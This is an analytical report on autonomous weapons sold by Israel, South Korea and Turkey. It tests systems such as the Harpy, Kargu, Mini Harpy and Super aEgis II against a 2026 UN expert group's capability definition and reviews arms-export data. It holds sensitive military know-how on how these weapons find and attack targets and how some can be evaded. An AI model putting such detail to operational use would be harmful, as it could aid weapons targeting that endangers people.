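# How Israel, South Korea and Turkey sell autonomous weapons, and how the sales affect international norms

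## Autonomous weapons, norms and the three exporters

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Israel, South Korea and Turkey make weapons with some or all of these abilities and sell them abroad. All three governments also take part in the United Nations talks in Geneva, where diplomats have debated for more than a decade whether and how to regulate such weapons. A treaty might settle what states come to regard as acceptable, but so might armies buying and using the weapons without anyone objecting.

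### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomy in this sense depends on which steps of an attack the machine carries out, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. Identifying a target means picking an object out of sensor data and classifying it, for example as a tank or a radar. Selecting means choosing one such object to attack. Engaging means applying force to it, by firing a gun or steering a drone into it. Flying is not one of these steps, so a drone that takes off, follows a route and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier chooses every target, though its maker's brochure may call it "autonomous".

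*So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. The directive covers weapons that, when activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The word "further" matters because a person still switches the weapon on, sends it somewhere and usually limits where and for how long it may search, and the definition concerns only what happens after that. The definition has not ended the argument even in Washington. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a continuing failure to agree on what the term means.

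A semi-autonomous weapon automates parts of an attack, such as navigation or tracking, but engages only targets a human has chosen. For example, the operator of a small attack drone might see a truck on the video feed and mark it. The drone then tracks the truck and steers into it, even if the radio link fails in the last seconds.

A human-supervised weapon can attack targets on its own while a human watches and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to protect ships. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, notes that guns of this type have been in service since the early 1980s and that more than twenty other states have adopted the Phalanx. In its automatic mode, the gun detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires faster than a sailor could give the order. The crew decides when to switch that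 mode on and when to halt it.

The clearest recent case of a weapon attacking with nobody choosing the targets or supervising comes from Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack in which ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The deaths make this better evidence than a sales brochure, but outsiders still depend heavily on the manufacturer's word for what the software did and what the operators left to it.

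These categories overlap. A Phalanx in automatic mode can do everything an autonomous weapon does, and the term "supervised" describes how its crew operates it. The 2012 directive therefore counted human-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The hardware doesn't reveal the category either. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. One model may wait for an operator to mark a target on a screen, while another with the same airframe and warhead attacks whatever its software classifies as a radar. A software update could turn one into the other, and a witness on the ground could not tell them apart by the explosion.

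### Paragraph 25 and the test of capability

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems decides by consensus, so one government can hold up a text by objecting. On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted a report containing elements for a possible future agreement. Paragraph 25 of that report is the closest states have come to a common definition of these weapons.

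*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post also by Sari on the blog EJIL: Talk!, reproduces the opening sentence. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

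Several of these words were new. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, required the combination to be "functionally integrated" and did not mention loss of life in its opening sentence. It also referred to a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks", a phrase missing from the adopted sentence.

Hours before the adoption, the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the Group had understood the paragraph. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the session, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. He said that a system's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and that the Group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. No delegation contested this reading when he invited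 responses.

The choice between a test of purpose and a test of capability matters for the Phalanx, a gun that navies buy mainly to destroy missiles, which carry no crew. Under a test of purpose, a government could have argued that such a gun is not a lethal autonomous weapon. That argument fails under a test of capability if the gun can also fire, unaided, at an aircraft with people in it. A loitering munition built with an autonomous mode likewise falls within paragraph 25, even if the army that receives it forbids the mode in its manual and never uses it. It is usually harder for outsiders to establish whether an army uses the mode than whether the munition has it.

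The Group also had to decide how much human instruction takes a weapon out of the category, since soldiers nearly always tell a weapon something about what to attack. Under the December draft, a system stayed in the category even if an operator set the parameters of its targets. The adopted sub-paragraph adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets". When delegations asked what the phrase meant, In den Bosch answered that it refers to targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system remains an autonomous weapon.

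If a commander watches six armoured vehicles park in a wood and sends munitions to hit them, software may decide which munition hits which vehicle, but a person chose the group. By implication, that attack alone does not bring the munitions within the characterisation. If the commander instead sends the same munitions along twenty kilometres of road to attack any armoured vehicle, the commander has chosen only a type of target. The software selects the individual vehicles, which nobody has seen and some of which may not have arrived yet. Because the test is what the munitions can do, any that can carry out the road attack count as autonomous weapons, even when they are used for the attack in the wood.

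Some cases fall between these two. If the software can recognise an armoured vehicle but cannot tell one from another, a seventh vehicle that drives into the wood after launch is as likely to be targeted as the original six. In practice, the weapon is then targeting a class of vehicle rather than the group a person chose. The chair's explanation does not resolve such cases.

The distinction matters legally because international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions in attack. According to the December GGE on LAWS draft, these obligations bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not … machines". A commander who has seen the six vehicles can judge before launch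 what is near them, while one who has named a class of target must make that judgement about places and times nobody has yet observed.

In den Bosch told the Group that the phrase "operating together" meant the same as the older wording about functional integration, but Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! post. Engineers design a launcher and its missile to work as an integrated system. In a modern military network, however, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it and whichever weapon is nearest may fire, with the parts changing from one attack to the next. Sari argues that, read literally, the phrase could make equipment that isn't a weapon count as part of one merely because it can feed information into such an attack. Governments might then have to put that equipment through a legal review, in which a state checks that a new weapon can be used lawfully before adopting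 it.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that Israel has reportedly used AI-enabled decision-support systems to inform targeting in Gaza, and that an earlier version of the Geneva text would not have covered such software. Paragraph 25 probably still does not cover the software if it proposes a target and an officer then orders the strike, because a person has selected the target. It probably does cover the combination of the same software and a weapon that fires on its output without an officer's order.

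Paragraph 25 prohibits nothing by itself. In den Bosch called it a working characterisation. Turkey's delegate said that she would not discuss the paragraph, but recorded her government's understanding that it is descriptive and leaves later understandings open. In den Bosch presented the report to the parties a week later, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcripts, with a recommendation that their review conference in November endorse its elements without prejudice to the result of future discussions.

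### Written rules and de facto norms

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct that states expect one another to follow. Most navies paint their warships grey, but this is a habit rather than a norm, because no government would protest if another country painted its warships blue.

Some norms are written down in binding treaties or non-binding political declarations. A de facto norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct that arises from what states do, whether or not it is written down. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the expectation that none will is stronger than any treaty the nuclear-armed states have signed on their use. Governments can also sign rules that their armies ignore.

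Customary international law is binding even though it is unwritten. It forms when states follow a practice consistently and believe the law requires them to. A de facto norm needs no such belief, since a government may think a practice acceptable without holding any view on whether the law requires it. Turkey's delegate drew this distinction in September 2026, when she said that accepting the Group's text did not amount to acknowledging its formulations as settled customary law.

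Norms can permit conduct as well as forbid it. Bode and Huelss, scholars at the University of Southern Denmark who wrote a book on autonomous weapons and international norms, look for norms in how armed forces develop and use weapons, as well as in what diplomats agree. A permissive norm might, for example, allow an army to send drones to attack any armoured vehicle in a combat zone without an operator choosing each target.

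Regular conduct is the most obvious evidence that a de facto norm exists. For conduct to be regular, several states must act alike over some time, in situations where they could have acted otherwise. The attack near Bakhmut, however significant, was a single attack by one side, so it does not establish regular conduct.

When governments defend their actions, they give reasons they expect others to accept, so their justifications can reveal norms. If an army insists that an officer approved every strike, that is evidence of a norm requiring approval. This holds even if the army is lying, because the lie would be pointless unless the audience expected approval. If armies stopped making this claim, the norm would probably be weakening.

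Reactions to breaches, such as protests, sanctions or a cancelled contract, can also be evidence of a norm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's call for new rules in response to the killings in Ukraine shows concern among commentators, but a norm among states needs governments to object. Silence is hard to interpret. Governments may say nothing because they accept a practice, because the offender is an ally, or because they cannot tell that a machine selected the target.

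The Phalanx comes closest to meeting these tests. More than twenty navies have bought it, it has been in service for over four decades, and governments can defend it with the same argument, that missiles arrive too fast for people to react. But they have accepted it as a gun for defending ships at sea, where there are few civilians and the usual target is a missile. It would take separate evidence to show that they accept a drone that searches for soldiers around a town.

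### Why Israel, South Korea and Turkey

A middle power here means a state below the great powers that can still affect markets and rules abroad. Israel, South Korea and Turkey are grouped together because each takes part in both of the processes being compared. Each has an arms industry that exports, and an army that faces armed adversaries nearby and can be the industry's first buyer. Each is also a party to the CCW, so it can help shape or block a text in the Group. The United States, China and Russia do all this too, on a larger scale, so a claim about the influence of smaller exporters has to be tested on states like these three.

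The label "middle power" fits the three countries unevenly. Scholars often reserve it for countries such as Canada and Australia that work through international institutions and broker compromises. South Korea fits this description best. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcripts, its delegate says on 3 September that Seoul is generally ready to accept the chair's text without changes, and urges others to be flexible. Turkey and South Korea both belong to MIKTA, a consultative group of middle powers, but Turkey also has one of NATO's largest armies and has sent forces into Syria and Libya. Israel fits worst, because it has about ten million people, relies on American military aid and is widely believed to possess nuclear weapons. Its influence on other armies also comes far more from its technology and combat record than from brokering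 compromises. South Korea has no comparable recent record of using its own weapons in war, so it cannot influence buyers that way as much.

The central question is whether sales of autonomous weapons by Israel, South Korea and Turkey, and the ways sellers and buyers use those weapons, do more than the CCW talks to determine what states do with such weapons and what they accept from one another.

A change in conduct after a sale does not by itself show that the sale influenced it. If a buyer adopts the exporter's training and operating rules along with its munitions, the sale has probably changed how the buyer's army fights. If the buyer would have bought a similar munition elsewhere and used it in the same way, the sale has changed little besides the supplier. The same test applies to the talks. A government that rewrites its targeting rules to match a Geneva text provides evidence of their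 influence, but one that endorses the text because it already complies with it does not.

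## What the exported weapons can do without an operator

The Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone that the Turkish company Baykar has sold to more than thirty countries, can fly by itself but is not an autonomous weapon. Software handles take-off, cruising and landing. A crew in a ground station watches video from a camera under the fuselage, identifies the objects on screen, and points a laser at its chosen target. The TB2 then releases a small bomb that steers towards the reflected laser light. If jamming cuts the radio link, the aircraft can fly home but can't attack, because the people who recognise and choose targets are on the ground. The TB2 therefore does not meet the capability test in paragraph 25.

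Other weapons from Israel, South Korea and Turkey use software for some or all of those steps. Much of the evidence about them comes from brochures, which are weak evidence of what a weapon does because companies write them to persuade buyers.

### Harpy: homing on radar

An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and its transmissions reveal its position. The Harpy, a loitering munition from the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), detects these transmissions with an anti-radiation seeker, a receiver that transmits nothing itself. Radars differ in frequency and pulse pattern, so software can compare an incoming signal with stored descriptions of the radars to attack. Sales text for the Harpy carried by another company, Palladyne AI, lists the ability to locate and identify frequencies. When a signal matches, the munition turns towards its source and dives.

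IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the munition "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Operators decide where to send it and, presumably, which kinds of radar it may attack. The brochure mentions no way for them to choose a target or call off the dive after launch, although IAI advertises an abort function for its other loitering munitions. IAI says on its website that an army can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location.

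That last feature puts the Harpy clearly within paragraph 25. People choose a type of target, enemy radars, and the munition finds one in a place that nobody may have checked. Soldiers usually work in or beside the radar, so an attack can kill them. The evidence is sales material, but it fits the design, because a munition that homes on radio signals without human guidance has to pick its target from the signals it receives.

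A radar crew can defeat the Harpy by switching off the transmitter. The munition can circle and wait for the signal to return, but a radar that stays silent may survive, though it can't protect anything while it is off. Decoy transmitters can also draw the munition away. Two armies may own the same model of radar, so a matching signal doesn't prove that the radar is hostile. The signal also doesn't show whether a school or an ambulance is next to the antenna, so an attack could harm bystanders. The current version attacks "a diverse range of radiating targets", according to Defense Advancement's *IAI to Deliver Long Range Loitering Munitions*, and accepting more kinds of signal creates more opportunities for a wrong match.

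### Harop: a camera and an operator

IAI developed the Harop from the Harpy, which had already caused a dispute between Israel and the United States over China. The trade publication FlightGlobal described an early Harop as a bigger munition with a 23-kilogram warhead and a camera. Its operator could select targets over a satellite link throughout a six-hour flight. IAI now lists the endurance as nine hours.

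IAI describes the operator's role in the Harop differently in different places. Its brochure, *HAROP* (2025), advertises a "man-in-the-loop attack" and the ability to abort. IAI also describes a control shelter from which soldiers can order or stop an engagement in real time. But in one sentence of the overview on its product page, IAI says the Harop itself seeks targets in a designated area, identifies them, plans a route and strikes, without mentioning an operator.

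These accounts are consistent if the software searches for and proposes a target and a person then approves it. That would make the Harop a semi-autonomous weapon, outside paragraph 25. But Airforce Technology, a trade website, lists an anti-radar homing system as well as a camera for the Harop, while the 2025 brochure lists only day and infrared cameras. A Harop that could home on a radar without approval would meet the test, as the Harpy does. IAI may have sold different versions, or the website may have mistakenly carried over a feature of the older Harpy. The Harop does not meet the test as its maker currently describes it, but that description comes from a marketing brochure.

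The Harop's dependence on an operator creates weaknesses that the Harpy doesn't have. The operator must judge from a video image whether a vehicle is military, and an enemy can jam the video link. IAI claims immunity to the jamming of satellite navigation, which the munition uses to find its position, but this doesn't protect the link to the operator. The brochure doesn't specify what a Harop does when that link fails. It might break off, continue towards a target the operator has already marked, or go on searching, and only in the last case would it be autonomous.

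### Kargu: a quadcopter with changing sales text

The Kargu, from the Turkish company STM, is a four-rotor drone that one soldier can carry and launch. The Kargu-2 is a later version, though STM now calls it simply the Kargu. The drone weighs about seven kilograms, flies for up to half an hour and has a range of ten kilometres. One of its warheads, meant for use against people, scatters 840 metal fragments.

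Recognition software trained on labelled pictures of vehicles and people marks similar shapes in video from the drone's day and infrared cameras. A separate tracking function keeps the marked object in the centre of the picture while the drone dives. The drone's autonomy depends on whether the operator or the software marks the object. Smoke, poor light or an unfamiliar vehicle can cause the software to misclassify an object, and the tracker can switch to another object that passes close by.

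STM's public account of who picks the target has changed. In 2018, MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* listed an "autonomous and precise hit" among the drone's features, along with onboard detection and classification and an abort function. In 2020, sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* still referred to "both autonomous and manual modes". STM's catalogue *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, which appears to date from August 2021, states that the operator fully performs the strike. By then a United Nations panel's report on Libya had made the drone notorious. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, repeats the catalogue's statement, while an Airforce Technology page credits the drone with destroying targets "without human intervention".

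STM may have removed a function, or it may have changed its advertising but not the software. It may also have used "autonomous" loosely in 2018, to mean that the drone could steer itself into a target a soldier had marked. The published texts are consistent with all three explanations, so it is still unclear whether the Kargu meets the test, although STM's current wording suggests that it doesn't.

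STM is adding a radio seeker to the Kargu, a drone small enough for a backpack, so that it can home on transmissions as the Harpy does. According to a newer STM brochure, also titled *KARGU*, the seeker can autonomously detect air defences, jamming equipment and the controllers of small attack drones, and the operator then carries out the attack. A person usually holds such a controller, so a drone that homes on its signal homes on that person. STM acknowledges that the seeker picks up friendly as well as hostile transmissions, so somebody has to tell them apart. The same page describes the seeker's integration as still in development.

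The most ambitious current offer is a Kargu swarm. STM describes drones that recognise and track objects, share tasks, rank targets and split into groups according to their mission or warhead. These functions cover identification and much of selection. In describing the swarm, STM does not explain who orders an attack, although elsewhere on the page it reserves the strike for the operator. The swarm falls within paragraph 25 if a soldier approves only an area and a type of target and the drones divide the targets among themselves, but not if a soldier must approve each target. Even then, approval could become less meaningful, because one person may have to check several video feeds at once.

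Yaylali, in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, reports that an unnamed European NATO country is buying STM's ordinary Kargu and will mount it on armoured vehicles as part of an "autonomous systems project". The project's name does not show that the drones select targets. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Air Defense Systems, Autonomous UAVs, and Counter-Drone Solutions* (2026) announces that eleven Israeli companies exhibited unmanned aircraft, "AI-based robotics" and other products at an air show in Singapore. Those product categories do not show that the systems select targets either.

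### Sentry guns

A sentry gun is a mounted weapon with cameras that watch a fixed area. South Korea's Samsung Techwin built one, the SGR-A1, for the border with North Korea. Nobody may enter the strip in front of the gun, so software that can tell a person from a deer can detect intruders. But recognising a human shape isn't enough to tell whether the intruder is an attacking soldier, a defector, a lost farmer or a soldier trying to surrender.

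Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. The legal website Lawfare cites the head of the Samsung team, Myung Ho Yoo, who said in 2007 that a human should make the ultimate decision about shooting. Lawfare infers that the robot could make the decision itself, but this is weak evidence because an engineer might say the same of a gun with no automatic mode. Lawfare also lists a university report for the US Navy's research office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations, all of which say the robot has an autonomous function. Their agreement is weaker evidence if some of them relied on the same early account. Samsung Techwin publicly denied that the robot had such a function.

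DoDAAM, the South Korean company that makes the Super aEgis II, has been more open. Army Guide's product listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety". The turret combines a colour camera, a thermal sensor and a laser rangefinder, and can detect a person at three kilometres by day and 2.2 at night. It can carry a heavy machine gun, a grenade launcher or a portable anti-aircraft missile. In a 2016 blog feature, *killer robots soldiers that never sleep*, DoDAAM engineer Jungsuk Park said that the original version had an auto-firing system and that customers asked for safeguards. In the version with safeguards, he said, an operator must enter a password to unlock the turret and then give a manual command to fire.

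The original version therefore meets the paragraph 25 test. Whether the version with safeguards also meets it depends on whether DoDAAM removed automatic firing or only blocked it. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site and a fairly weak source on this point, reports that the company can modify most of the safety features at a customer's request, so that software controls the gun. It also reports that the South Korean military has tested the turret extensively in autonomous mode, but that it is unclear whether the weapon has ever fired on people in that mode. According to StrategyPage, a remote gun failed to fire during a border incident in 2020.

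The South Korean company Hanwha has since put similar technology on an armed, wheeled robot, the Arion-SMET, which uses a neural network to detect and track soldiers and can locate the source of gunfire. Aju News, a South Korean outlet, reports that the robot needs a human operator's approval to shoot. If no setting removes that requirement, the robot does not meet the test.

### Air defence and vehicle protection

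Rockets and missiles are easier for software to classify than people or trucks, because few other things move as they do. Iron Dome, which the Israeli company Rafael makes to protect towns, uses radar to track a rocket soon after launch. A computer uses the rocket's path to predict where it will land. The system lets the rocket fall if it is heading for open ground. If a town is at risk, the computer calculates where to meet the rocket, and an interceptor flies there and explodes close by. The crew has a few seconds to approve or stop the interceptor's launch.

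South Korea's M-SAM II, which uses missiles made by LIG Nex1, works on the same principle against larger targets. Its radar tracks ballistic missiles and aircraft, and a control post assigns interceptors to them. Gulf states have bought it.

Both systems can shoot at aircraft as well as at incoming rockets, which carry no people. As with the Phalanx, each meets the paragraph 25 test if it can launch at a crewed aircraft without a command from its operators. Air-defence systems commonly have such a mode because a mass attack can leave too little time to approve every shot, but public descriptions do not show exactly what the exported versions of these two allow.

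Both can run out of interceptors in a large attack, but misclassification is the more serious failure. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. Its operators had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and little information besides what the computer displayed. As armies have automated air defence, operators have moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Specialists in how people work with machines regard this as a serious problem, because people who spend hours watching a system that rarely makes mistakes find it hard to notice when it does.

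Trophy, also from Rafael, leaves even less time. Radar panels around a tank detect an approaching anti-tank rocket, software calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it, all within a fraction of a second. The crew can switch Trophy on or off but cannot approve individual shots. Early versions offered little protection against explosives dropped from directly above. The burst is also dangerous to infantry beside the tank.

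That danger makes Trophy hard to classify. It identifies, selects and engages targets without human help, but the targets are munitions. Paragraph 25 requires a system to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", but does not require the person killed to be the target. Read literally, it covers a Trophy that kills a nearby soldier while destroying a rocket. Few governments are likely to have intended this, but they can't exclude Trophy by citing its protective purpose, because the test is what a system can do.

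### Mini Harpy: one munition, two modes

The hardest case is a weapon whose user can choose how much to automate. IAI's Mini Harpy weighs 50 kilograms, carries a seven-kilogram warhead and has a range of 100 kilometres. It combines the Harpy's radar seeker with cameras like the Harop's. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of all types of stationary and moving targets, but also a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. On the product page, IAI offers operator control or "Fully Autonomous operation as an option".

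Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, one of the earliest accounts, described a munition that could lock on to radars and also had camera guidance with a person in the loop. This could mean that software selected only radars, with a person selecting all other targets. IAI now uses the phrase "targets of all types", which suggests that the automatic mode also works with the cameras. That would be a much larger capability, but nothing in the sales material demonstrates it.

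Suppose an army buys Mini Harpys but its own rules, set out in a manual, forbid the autonomous mode. An operator sees a missile launcher on the video feed, marks it and confirms the attack. A person has chosen the target, and the munition only tracks and strikes it. The next day, the enemy jams the operator's link to the munitions, so the commander overrides the manual and sends another Mini Harpy over a valley to attack any radar that transmits. The software then chooses the target, as it does in a Harpy.

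The answer under Paragraph 25 is the same for both days, because on Monday the munition was already capable of Tuesday's attack. The abort function does not change this. It lets a person stop an attack while the link works, but the munition can attack without that person.

A government could object by citing the exception for specific targets. According to the United Nations transcript, the draft that Singapore's delegate read aloud on 1 September excludes a system "when" personnel determine the specific target or group of targets. The word "when" could be read to mean that whether the Mini Harpy falls within the category depends on how it is used each time. Israel's delegate argued in the same session that the essential question was who determines the target. She said that once people have determined a specific target, they have already made the critical judgement.

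Norway's delegate said the exception would cover, for example, one particular enemy vehicle, identified by its licence plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", but not three known combatants in different parts of the battlefield. Being an enemy vehicle would not be enough to make something part of a specific group. On this understanding, the exception covers Monday's attack but not Tuesday's, even though the same munition can make both. The chair's recorded reading supports counting the Mini Harpy in both cases. Under the opposing reading, whether a munition belongs in the category would depend on each attack, so outsiders would have to know how every munition was used.

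The paragraph's wording also affects which weapons fall within the category. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel wanted it to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage, and opposed going back to "can". "To" would have left much more room than the adopted phrase, "capable of", to argue that a munition built mainly for use with an operator is outside the category.

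It is unclear whether IAI's words "as an option" mean that an operator selects the autonomous mode before or during a flight, or that a buyer orders it with the munition. If every Mini Harpy contains the mode, every one meets the test, even if a password blocks the mode. If IAI leaves the software out of a particular delivery, those munitions can't select targets by themselves and don't meet the test. They would meet it once IAI added the software in an update. The chair's explanation does not address capabilities that a supplier could add later.

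### How the systems compare

In the table, "brochure only" marks a verdict that rests on sales material alone.

| System | Maker | Functions automated | Operator's role | Meets the paragraph 25 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | Baykar, Turkey | Flight | Chooses each target and marks it with a laser | No |
| Harpy | IAI, Israel | Search for radars, identification, selection, attack | Sets the mission before launch | Yes (brochure only) |
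| Harop | IAI, Israel | Flight, search, possibly identification | Approves or aborts the attack | No, on the maker's current description (brochure only) |
| Mini Harpy | IAI, Israel | All steps in autonomous mode | Chooses the target, or leaves this to the software | Yes, if the autonomous mode is installed (brochure only) |
| Kargu | STM, Turkey | Navigation, recognition, tracking | Carries out the strike, according to STM | Unclear; STM's older sales text suggests yes (brochure only) |
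| Kargu swarm | STM, Turkey | Recognition, sharing of tasks, ranking of targets | Not specified for the swarm | Unclear (brochure only) |
| SGR-A1 | Samsung Techwin, South Korea | Detection and tracking; automatic firing disputed | Decides whether to fire, according to the maker | Disputed |
| Super aEgis II | DoDAAM, South Korea | Detection, tracking, aiming; firing in the original version | Unlocks the gun and fires it in the safeguarded version | Yes for the original; otherwise depends on the software |
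| Arion-SMET | Hanwha, South Korea | Detection, tracking, locating gunfire | Approves each shot | No, if approval cannot be switched off |
| Iron Dome | Rafael, Israel | Tracking, prediction of impact, calculation of the interception | Approves or stops launches | Probably, if it can fire at aircraft without approval |
| M-SAM II | LIG Nex1 and partners, South Korea | Tracking, assignment of interceptors | Supervises and authorises launches | Probably, if it can fire at aircraft without approval |
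| Trophy | Rafael, Israel | All steps, against incoming munitions | Switches the system on or off | Yes on a literal reading, though open to challenge |

### Why outsiders cannot see a software mode

An inspector who opened a Mini Harpy could find its cameras, its radar seeker and the antenna for its data link. These parts limit what the munition can do. A weapon with no data link cannot take orders in flight, so either people chose its target before launch or software chooses it. Finding a data link proves much less, because the weapon may still be able to attack without orders.

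Code and settings determine the mode. The processor that keeps a marked truck in the centre of the picture may also be able to pick out an unmarked one. A technician can add, delete or lock this function without changing the weapon's exterior. Counting launchers or photographing them from a satellite can show how many weapons an army owns, but not which mode they have. The argument over the SGR-A1 could therefore continue for years even though journalists had seen the gun.

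Watching an attack gives little evidence of whether the software or an operator chose the target. If a drone dives into a truck after its radio link fails, the software may have chosen the truck, or an operator may have marked it seconds earlier. Recordings from the ground station could settle the matter if they showed the video and the time of each command, but the attacking army holds them and has reasons to keep them secret. A memory chip might survive in the wreckage, but the explosion may have damaged it and the maker may have encrypted its contents.

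A buyer with the complete system could test for an autonomous mode by placing dummy vehicles on a range, launching the munition, cutting its link to the operator and seeing whether it attacks. A strike on a vehicle that nobody had marked as a target would be strong evidence of such a mode. If the munition did not attack, the test would show only that this version of the software, with these settings, did not attack those dummies. The test would not reveal a mode that needs a code from the manufacturer.

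Inspectors could get a firmer answer by reading the source code, if they could also confirm that the weapons in service run the same code. Governments have not agreed to anything like this. Before the Group adopted its report in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data.

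## How large the trade is and what export records leave out

Israel, South Korea and Turkey together supplied 9.2 per cent of the major weapons delivered across borders from 2021 to 2025, while the United States supplied 42 per cent, according to the SIPRI fact sheet *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). These shares cover everything from frigates to guided bombs, and most of these weapons have a crew or an operator who picks the targets. Nobody publishes a separate figure for autonomous weapons.

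### Shares, customers and other sellers

| | Israel | South Korea | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world exports, 2021–25 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 42% |
| Share of world exports, 2016–20 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 36% |
| Growth in volume between the periods | 56% | 24% | 122% | 27% |
| Main customers, with share of the exporter's total | India 29%, Germany 21%, United States 7.8% | Poland 58%, Philippines 18%, UAE 9.5% | Pakistan 16%, UAE 12%, Ukraine 8.4% | Saudi Arabia 12%, Ukraine 9.4%, Japan 8.9% |

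Turkey's exports grew fastest, but from less than 1 per cent of the market. The three countries together gained 2.6 percentage points of market share and the United States gained six, so the smaller exporters have not been replacing it. Russia's share fell from 21 per cent to 6.8 per cent, which allowed nearly every other exporter's share to grow. Israel's exports grew even though, as George and colleagues note, governments were increasingly reluctant to buy from it because of the civilian death toll in Gaza.

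Shares of world arms exports understate how much some buyers depend on these suppliers. In 2021–25, Israel provided 55 per cent of Germany's arms imports. South Korea provided 47 per cent of Poland's, slightly more than the United States did, and 42 per cent of the Philippines'. Turkey has no comparable customer among the largest importers. It supplied 7 per cent of Pakistan's imports, while China supplied 80 per cent. Turkey was, however, the third-largest supplier to sub-Saharan Africa. A country that provides half of another's arms imports can probably influence how its soldiers train, though what they learn depends on the weapon.

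South Korea mostly sells crewed weapons. According to a SIPRI background paper, it exported mainly artillery, ships and aircraft until the late 2010s and has since added armoured vehicles, missiles and air defence. At the end of 2025 its customers were waiting for 820 tanks and more than 1,100 artillery pieces. *What are Korea's flagship K-defense exports?* (Lee, 2026) describes seven systems, but only the M-SAM II air-defence system (also called Cheongung-II) appears in the comparison above.

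Israel had at least 78 land-based surface-to-air missile systems on order or preselected for export, more than any other of the ten largest suppliers. The largest identifiable trade in weapons that may be autonomous is therefore in systems that armies buy mainly to stop missiles and aircraft. Like sales of the Phalanx, these sales are poor evidence that governments accept munitions that search for soldiers.

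Some other sellers outside the great powers are smaller still. Iran had 0.3 per cent of world exports, but 73 per cent of its exports went to Russia, including one-way attack drones that Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. Poland's share rose from almost nothing to 1.0 per cent, with 94 per cent of its exports going to Ukraine. Ukraine had only 0.3 per cent, because its army needs most of what its factories make. The United Arab Emirates isn't among SIPRI's 25 largest suppliers for 2021–25, though it ranked in the top 20 for 2015–19. Béraud-Sudreau, Lopes da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging Suppliers in the Global Arms Trade*, call the UAE's export numbers "particularly uncertain". They also argue that small volumes can affect a regional conflict as much as large ones, and Iran's drone exports to Russia support that argument.

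### What the three governments report

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026) puts the contracts that Israeli companies signed in 2025 at $19.2 billion, nearly 30 per cent more than in 2024. The total is based on the companies' own reports, according to a footnote in the ministry's slides, *Israel Defense Exports Update*. According to the slides, exports quadrupled in a decade, but the chart in them starts at $5.8 billion in 2015, which makes the increase 3.3-fold. The ministry usually publishes its annual total in June, so a figure for 2026 is some months away.

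*K-defense exports enter new phase* (Lee, 2026) puts South Korea's arms exports at $9.5 billion for 2024 and $15.4 billion for 2025, citing the country's Export-Import Bank. The head of the arms procurement agency also gave the $15.4 billion figure in a speech, reported in *이용철 "방사청 개청 20년...방산 수출 70배로 성장* (최, 2026). These figures are probably for signed contracts, since South Korean governments have generally counted arms exports when companies sign. A single Polish order can move the total by billions.

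Lee also cites a forecast of more than $27 billion for 2026, but the order books give reason to doubt it. *K2·K9 납품에 줄어든 K-방산 곳간··· 2027년 반등 이끌 계약은* (이, 2026) reported in November that the main South Korean arms companies had 95.3 trillion won of undelivered orders, 5.9 per cent less than a year before, mainly because they lacked large new contracts. A backlog normally shrinks when deliveries exceed new orders. If the forecast refers to new contracts, the companies would have to sign some very large ones late in the year to reach it.

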